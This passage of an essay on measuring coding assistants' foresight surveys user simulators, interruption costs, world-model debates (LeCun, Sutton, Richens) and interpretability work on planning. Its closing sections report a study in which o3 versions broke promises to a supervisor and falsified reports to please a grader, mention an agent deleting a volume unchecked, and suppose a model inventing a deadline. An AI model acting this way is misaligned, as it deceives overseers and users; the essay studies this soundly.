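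The silent runs contain no forecasts to score, so the team needs another way to detect foresight. It can prepare each task in two versions that look the same at the start. In the dangerous version, a script in another folder uses the key's old name, while in the safe version the script uses a different key. The assistant can tell which version it has by searching for the old name. If it foresees the problem, it should rename the key freely in the safe version, and update the script or warn the colleague in the dangerous one.

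The measure of foresight is how much more often the assistant warns the colleague in the dangerous version than in the safe one. An assistant that warns her in 90% of dangerous cases and 85% of safe ones is mostly just cautious, while one that warns her in 70% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones has usually detected the script. Studies that include only dangerous cases, such as Tang and colleagues' records of risky actions, can't distinguish foresight from general caution.

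In the runs with forecasts, the two versions also help to locate a failure:

| When the team adds the hazard | The action changes | The action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast changes | The assistant foresees the problem and probably uses the forecast | It foresees the problem and goes ahead |
| The forecast stays the same | It avoids the problem without reporting it | It doesn't foresee the problem |

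To fill in this table, the team would need to run each version perhaps ten times, because an assistant may behave differently from one run to the next. Kim and colleagues compared agents that repeated or avoided things that had annoyed a user in the past, but they told each agent which to do. The test proposed here instead changes the situation and checks whether the assistant notices without being told.

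### Who plays the user

Ideally, the person who made the request would judge the result. Reactions from recorded sessions are easier to get. Baumann and colleagues labelled the corrections, rejections and failure reports in their sessions, which are close to the outcomes in the third forecast. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. But when a new assistant acts differently from the recorded one, a person or a program has to play the user.

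Language models can conveniently play the user in these tests, but they are easier to please than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators playing airline or shop customers in the same 165 tasks. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators volunteered more information and complained less. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to coding, but if simulated developers complain too little, predictions that a developer will accept the assistant's work would look more accurate than they are.

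The study also supports scoring test results separately from the user's judgment. People considered the agent successful in 71% of the interactions that failed the automatic check, and considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

Evidence on simulated developers is more encouraging. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), 60% of simulated follow-up messages contained all the requirements in the real developer's message, and another 30% contained some of them. These figures cover only the 171 of 210 cases in which both the developer and the simulator had something substantial to say, so they leave out any case where the developer objected and the simulator didn't, the kind of mistake that would matter most here. In Kim and colleagues' study, 16 people read simulated versions of themselves and marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them,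 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them.

Kim and colleagues' simulator wouldn't work for the altered cases, because its simulated user reacts only to things for which the original session has evidence. If the team adds a script and it breaks, the simulated user will ignore the outage because the real user never saw that script break.

Quality checks on simulated users can miss many faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, for example by telling them to approve broken work or to favour one agent. They then applied the quality checks from four earlier studies. No set of checks detected more than six of the ten faults, and some combined scores were higher for the simulators told to approve broken work. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but the researchers had designed them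 after seeing what the others missed.

A sensible compromise is to use simulated users for most runs and real developers for a smaller sample that includes every altered case. If the assistants rank differently with the two groups, the team should trust the ranking from the developer runs.

### When a warning is worth the interruption

An assistant could do well in the dangerous cases by warning people constantly, but the warnings would break developers' concentration. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover when interrupted while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when interrupted during work on architecture or security.

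Recovery times like these change the values in the office example. If asking the colleague also breaks her concentration for 15 minutes, the value of asking and then renaming the key falls from 5 to −10. That is still much better than the −29 for renaming it immediately, but leaving the key alone would be better than either. The agent could also wait until she finishes what she is doing.

Experiments with proactive assistants, which offer help without being asked, suggest that timing and frequency matter a great deal, and that measuring only the code is not enough to detect users' irritation. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 61 students an ordinary chat assistant and one of three proactive versions, all based on GPT-4o. Students passed 12% to 18% more test cases with the proactive versions than with the ordinary one. Two versions waited at least 20 seconds between rounds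 of suggestions, and 80% to 90% of their users preferred them to the ordinary assistant. The third waited only 5 seconds and made more suggestions at a time. Its users passed 12% more test cases than with the ordinary assistant, but only 45% preferred it, and some called it distracting or annoying.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional developers for five working days. The developers opened 52% of the suggestions that appeared after they had saved a finished change to the project's history. They opened 31% of the suggestions that appeared just after they had rejected one of the AI's edits, and dismissed 62%. Timing may not fully explain the difference, since the first kind of suggestion reviewed finished work and the second followed up on a rejected edit. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable.

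Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* proposes that an agent should weigh the harm of each interruption against its expected benefit and treat silence as a decision. The essay offers no data, but the altered cases could supply some. In the safe version of a task, silence is right, and every warning is a false alarm that wastes minutes. The team can add those minutes to the time lost to outages that the assistant failed to prevent in the dangerous version. The assistant with the lowest total has made the best use of its foresight, provided that the mix of safe and dangerous tasks resembles ordinary work.

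### Harms that appear later

The test ends when the user responds, so it would miss failures that appear later, for example in a program that needs the old key but runs only once a quarter. A change might pass all of the project's tests but make the code so confusing that the next developer introduces a bug. The user may also accept a flawed change without noticing the flaw, and the forecast "accept" would then count as correct.

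Researchers have tried to study such effects by following agents' code after it becomes part of a project, often by measuring how long it stays unchanged. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes studies that disagree about who maintains this code, and lists choices that could affect their conclusions, such as whether to count third-party code that an agent copied into the project. Survival is also a poor measure of harm, because code may last because it works well, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to change it.

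The team could add a fourth forecast, the probability that somebody will have to repair or remove the change within six months, and score it then. This would capture some of the later harm, at least when people record why they made the repair. By then, though, the company would probably be using a different model.

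## What foresight implies for theories of intelligence

A good test of forecasts would help a company choose a coding assistant. It would also provide evidence in an older dispute about whether intelligence requires a model that predicts the results of actions, and whether language models have such a model.

Kenneth Craik, who introduced the idea of trying out actions on a mental model, argued in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that intelligence requires this kind of foresight. An organism without such a model has to try the actions for real.

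Craik thought a model had to work like the thing it represents in the respects that matter, but didn't have to look like it. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, which represents the tides with pulleys and levers. He also allowed for models made of symbols. An engineer, for example, describes a planned bridge in numbers, calculates, and uses the results to build a bridge that stands. By this standard, a system that handles only text could have a world model, provided its conclusions match what happens.

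Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton both argue that intelligence needs such a model and that language models lack one. They give different reasons, and different evidence would prove each of them wrong.

### LeCun on physical consequences

LeCun told an audience in April that "almost none" of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He uses "world model" in the narrow sense, which requires predicting the results of actions.

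*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses two things that LeCun thinks are missing, one of which is the prediction itself. Next-word prediction works because the number of words is limited, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video. If someone lets go of a pen balanced on her hand, anyone can predict that it will fall, but not which way. LeCun therefore wants to train systems on video and other sensor data to predict only the features that are predictable.

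He also thinks a "pure" language model lacks search, meaning that it produces an answer without comparing possible futures. He accepts that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, but he no longer counts those as pure language models.

LeCun makes one large exception. In Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*, he calls language models "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, but he also says they work well in coding and mathematics, where manipulating symbols is much of the reasoning. (His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build the alternative, and Gamble writes as an investor in it.)

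The exception covers much of what coding agents do, including ANTE's forecasts of test results and predictions about whether a program will find a renamed key. Outside the exception, GPT-5.4's success at avoiding hazards in the kitchen study is some evidence against LeCun's view. But the kitchen consisted of written rules, so the study shows less about physical understanding than a test in a real kitchen would.

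"Completely incapable" is therefore too strong, but the claim about agents is closer to the truth if it describes what they usually do. Most agents with an exact simulator seldom used it, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a volume without checking what was on it. A better world model alone wouldn't fix this, because an agent also has to consult it.

LeCun repeated his argument in Seoul in October. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆*). This comparison shows that machines learn physical skills slowly, but a language model might still be able to predict what happens when a car brakes on ice.

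Later that month, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study more directly relevant to the dispute. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports their claim that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If they are right, language models form such a picture very inefficiently. But they would still form one, so the result wouldn't support "completely incapable".

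Developers can also train a language model as a world model in LeCun's sense. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change, and Meta's Code World Model learned to predict how a computer responds to an agent. Both deal with worlds made of text and software, so LeCun could say they fall under his exception.

A language model would count as evidence against his view if it predicted the physical results of actions in situations unlike those in its training data, and chose better actions because of those predictions. Answering questions about falling pens isn't enough, since the answers may be in the training text.

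### Sutton on surprise

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, denied three claims about language models in Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*.

Sutton argued that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, people have a model of the world, and language models only mimic people. Patel replied that anyone can ask a language model how a user might respond and get a prediction. Sutton agreed that the model would answer well, but denied that its answer is a prediction "in the substantive sense", because nothing in the model changes when the user responds differently from what it predicted. He also denied that language models have a goal, because predicting the next word doesn't influence which word comes.

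What people say and what happens are harder to separate than Sutton suggests. A model continuing a story about a dropped glass does better if it can predict that glass breaks. Training text also includes error messages and program output, which come from computers rather than from people describing them.

ANTE answers part of the second objection, because its training adjusts the network when a forecast turns out wrong. The training also rewards the agent for solving the task, which is a goal in Sutton's sense. But this learning ends when training does. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra revised its guesses about a game's rules as it played, but playing the game did not change its network.

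A serious objection about learning on the job remains. Sutton argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, and that an employee becomes useful by learning what particular colleagues like, "as opposed to what average people like". His argument fits the game experiments in which models failed to improve over repeated rounds with the same player.

Observing an assistant that works with the same colleague for months could settle the point. Suppose it wrongly predicts that she will accept the renamed key. It learns from surprise if, without a reminder, it is more careful when it later wants to move one of her folders, and if its errors about her keep shrinking. Sutton expects such learning to change the network itself. If an assistant could learn this way by keeping good notes, without any change to the network, his claim about what is missing would be wrong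 in practice.

Sutton also thinks that human text is a bad place to start, because methods that learn from experience have in the past outperformed methods built on human knowledge. Patel thinks a language model can be the starting point for learning from experience. ANTE took Patel's approach, beginning with imitation and then learning from experience. Its success shows that this approach works so far, but Sutton's claim is about which method will work best in the long run.

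### What competence guarantees

LeCun and Sutton start from how language models learn, whereas Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start from what an agent can do. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued the opposite in 1991, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy.

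The proof makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules don't change.
- The agent sees the whole state, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- The agent can pursue goals made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, including goals that it can meet in either of two ways.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

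The central idea resembles working out someone's beliefs by offering them bets. Suppose a service restarts successfully 70% of the time. An observer tells an agent to restart the service ten times and commit to one of two goals, either at most $r$ successful restarts or more than $r$. Because the agent can't influence whether a restart succeeds, it should commit to the more likely goal.

When $r$ is 6, "more than 6" is more likely, with a 65% chance. When $r$ is 7, "at most 7" is more likely, with a 62% chance. An observer who sees a perfect agent switch from "more than" to "at most" as $r$ goes from 6 to 7 can infer, without asking it for a probability, that the service restarts between about 65% and 74% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete world model.

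A real agent makes mistakes, so its switching point is less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability is at most:

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

$P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate from the agent's choices. The table shows the largest possible error for an agent with $\delta = 0.1$.

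| True probability | Steps in the longest goals | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11 | 22 points |
| 70% | 101 | 7 points |
| 70% | 10,001 | 0.7 points |
| 1% | 101 | 1.5 points |

The last row matters most for the failures described earlier. If an action has a 1% chance of causing an outage, an agent that handles 101-step goals nearly as well as possible could still treat that chance as zero. Richens and colleagues note that agents needn't learn about rare events, so an agent can be very competent overall and still fail to predict that a routine command occasionally destroys a database.

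The researchers also tried a version of the method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the last assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work now, but not how likely that action is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its choices. For example, an agent whose only goal is a clearer name in the settings file achieves it as soon as it renames the key, even though the change breaks the colleague's script a step later.

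The theorem also doesn't cover agents that see only part of the situation. This is the normal case when people are involved, because an agent can't see what a colleague believes. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to such settings. The theorem proves only that an agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. To extract the model, somebody has to give the agent a long series of either-or goals, and the agent may never consider such choices on its own before it acts.

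The theorem supports LeCun's view that reliable agents need world models, but it also means that he can't accept that language models are broadly competent at long tasks while denying that they have world models. Nobody has shown that today's agents meet the theorem's conditions. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, solved too few issues for the theorem to apply, so its overconfident forecasts don't contradict the theorem.

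An observation could show that the theorem has little bearing on real agents, though it could not refute the theorem itself. If an agent reliably completed long and varied projects even though its choices between either-or goals implied wildly wrong probabilities for common events, then real work must differ from the theorem's assumptions in some important way.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers can also look for predictions inside the network, which is useful because a model's own account of its reasoning can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

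In the same 2025 work, the researchers studied how the model writes rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, for "rabbit" and "habit". The model was therefore already representing possible rhymes before it wrote the line, rather than looking for one only at the end.

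To check that these features mattered, the researchers suppressed them and added one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the last word, but only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The rest of the line changed to suit the new word. For example, a line about a peaceful night became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

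The finding shows that a network trained to predict one word at a time can choose a later word and write towards it. However, the researchers found features for the later word in only about half of the poems, and the model was anticipating its own output. Sutton's objection still stands, because choosing the word "rabbit" doesn't require predicting how the world, or a reader, will respond.

Later studies of open models have reproduced part of the result. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define a plan more strictly, as an internal representation that causes the model both to prepare for a later word and to write it. A model that writes "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" early, but it doesn't need "Austin" to write "is".

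They then asked Qwen-3 models to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only because the next word should be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters usually chose "an". Removing its features for "accountant" made it worse at choosing the article, and strengthening similar features in models that had failed made them better. In rhyming couplets, however, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

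Finding a future word inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three families of models, and more clearly in larger ones. But when they altered that activity, only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. *What's the plan?* (2026), which is more favourable to the view that models use this information, describes steering open models towards a different rhyme and measuring whether the words before the rhyme change too.

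The most direct challenge comes from *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), which repeated the intervention on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced all of the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

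Jacopin says this limits the original finding but doesn't refute it, which seems right. His models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and he had to find the features by another method. But nobody outside Anthropic has checked the original experiment from start to finish, because the model is private. If researchers applied Anthropic's method to large open models and found that changes at the line break made no difference, that would count against rhyme planning as a general ability of language models.

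### Tracking what two characters know

A language model that plans its own sentence may still have no representation of other people's minds. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) examines this with short stories in which two characters each fill a container and may not know what the other has done.

As the network reads, it gives each character, object and content an internal marker for the order in which it appears. When asked what one character believes, the network uses these markers to look back and fetch the right content. If the story adds that one character can see the other, another marker lets the network also fetch what the second character did. The researchers confirmed this by moving markers from one story into another, which changed the answers as expected.

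This is better evidence than a correct answer alone, because it shows what the answer depends on. But the mechanism resembles record-keeping and may not be specific to reasoning about minds. Sahin and colleagues' results with photographs and code also suggest this. Neither study tests causal theory of mind, which treats beliefs as causes of behaviour.

Both studies also examined models that were answering questions. The idea that such mechanisms guide behaviour would be weaker if they worked normally while an agent read about a colleague, but disabling them did not change whether the agent warned her.

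### The message to Priya

Ankit Maloo, who works on reinforcement learning for agents, attributes the problem to how developers grade models. His essay *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models* (2026) describes a new employee who needs feedback from Priya, an overworked designer. ChatGPT drafts a polite Slack message asking her to look at some files when she has a moment, with "no rush at all". A friend who works in finance thinks the message is perfect.

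A colleague who has been at the company for three years says not to send it. Priya will read "no rush" as "not urgent" and put the message behind everything with a deadline. She also can't tell whether the request will take ten minutes or two hours, so she has a reason to avoid it. The colleague suggests asking for 15 minutes before Friday and naming the exact problem.

The friend judged the text, while the colleague predicted what Priya would do with it. Maloo argues that training makes models resemble the friend, because human raters see a message in isolation and approve of it if it seems helpful and polite. The raters never find out whether Priya replied, whereas experts learn from the reply or the lack of one.

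He compares programming to chess, where the best move depends only on the board, and negotiation to poker, where it depends on what the other players know and intend. He expects language models to do well at chess-like work. But he adds that software engineering has a chess-like core surrounded by poker-like work, such as guessing what a client really wants or how other developers will misuse a program. The renamed key fits this description, since the difficulty lies in taking the colleague into account rather than in making the edit.

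The example is convincing but invented, so the colleague's prediction is as untested as ChatGPT's draft. Researchers could test both by sending each kind of message to many busy people and counting the replies. If models trained only on raters' opinions got as many useful replies as experienced colleagues did, that would count against Maloo. The evidence so far is mixed, since o3 seldom asked people what they wanted but persuaded them at least as often as human persuaders did.

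### Pleasing the grader

Some recipients do affect a model's training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt, and a model that can predict the grader's response will score higher. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models learn to make such predictions.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model aims to please the grader or help the user, because both aims usually lead to the same actions. Researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership prefer. They trained one copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. If the copies' behaviour then differs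 in line with the grader's preferences, the model is following the grader.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then can't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often the promise was broken by two versions of o3, one from early and one from late in a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
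|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify a report. They also gave models beliefs about trivial matters, such as whether the grader prefers single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often. Their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The trend was weaker and less consistent on two of the four main tests.

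Evidence from inside networks supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally, and that interfering with that representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

This answers Maloo in one respect. Models aren't limited to judging text in isolation, because training can make their behaviour depend heavily on how they expect someone to respond. But the study gave the models their beliefs about the grader, which was an automated program with fixed criteria. A model writing to Priya has to infer what she wants from very little evidence, and the message may change her opinion of the sender. The experiment is closer to the revealed version of MindGames than to the hidden one.

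The study supports him in another respect. If models learn to satisfy whoever scores them, and the scorer looks only at the text, they will learn to write text that scores well. Maloo's remedy is to score models on outcomes, such as whether Priya gave feedback. He admits that this is hard, because nobody knows whether an email was right until the negotiation has ended. It would count against his diagnosis if models trained on real outcomes predicted people's responses no better than models trained on ratings. The earlier negotiation experiments give him some support, since training on the results of conversations led to better deals, although only with other language models.

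The broken promises suggest another problem with the remedy. A model that gets credit whenever Priya replies could learn to describe her workload accurately and ask for 15 minutes, but it could also learn to invent a deadline. Both messages would get a reply, so they would earn the same credit until Priya found out the deadline was invented.
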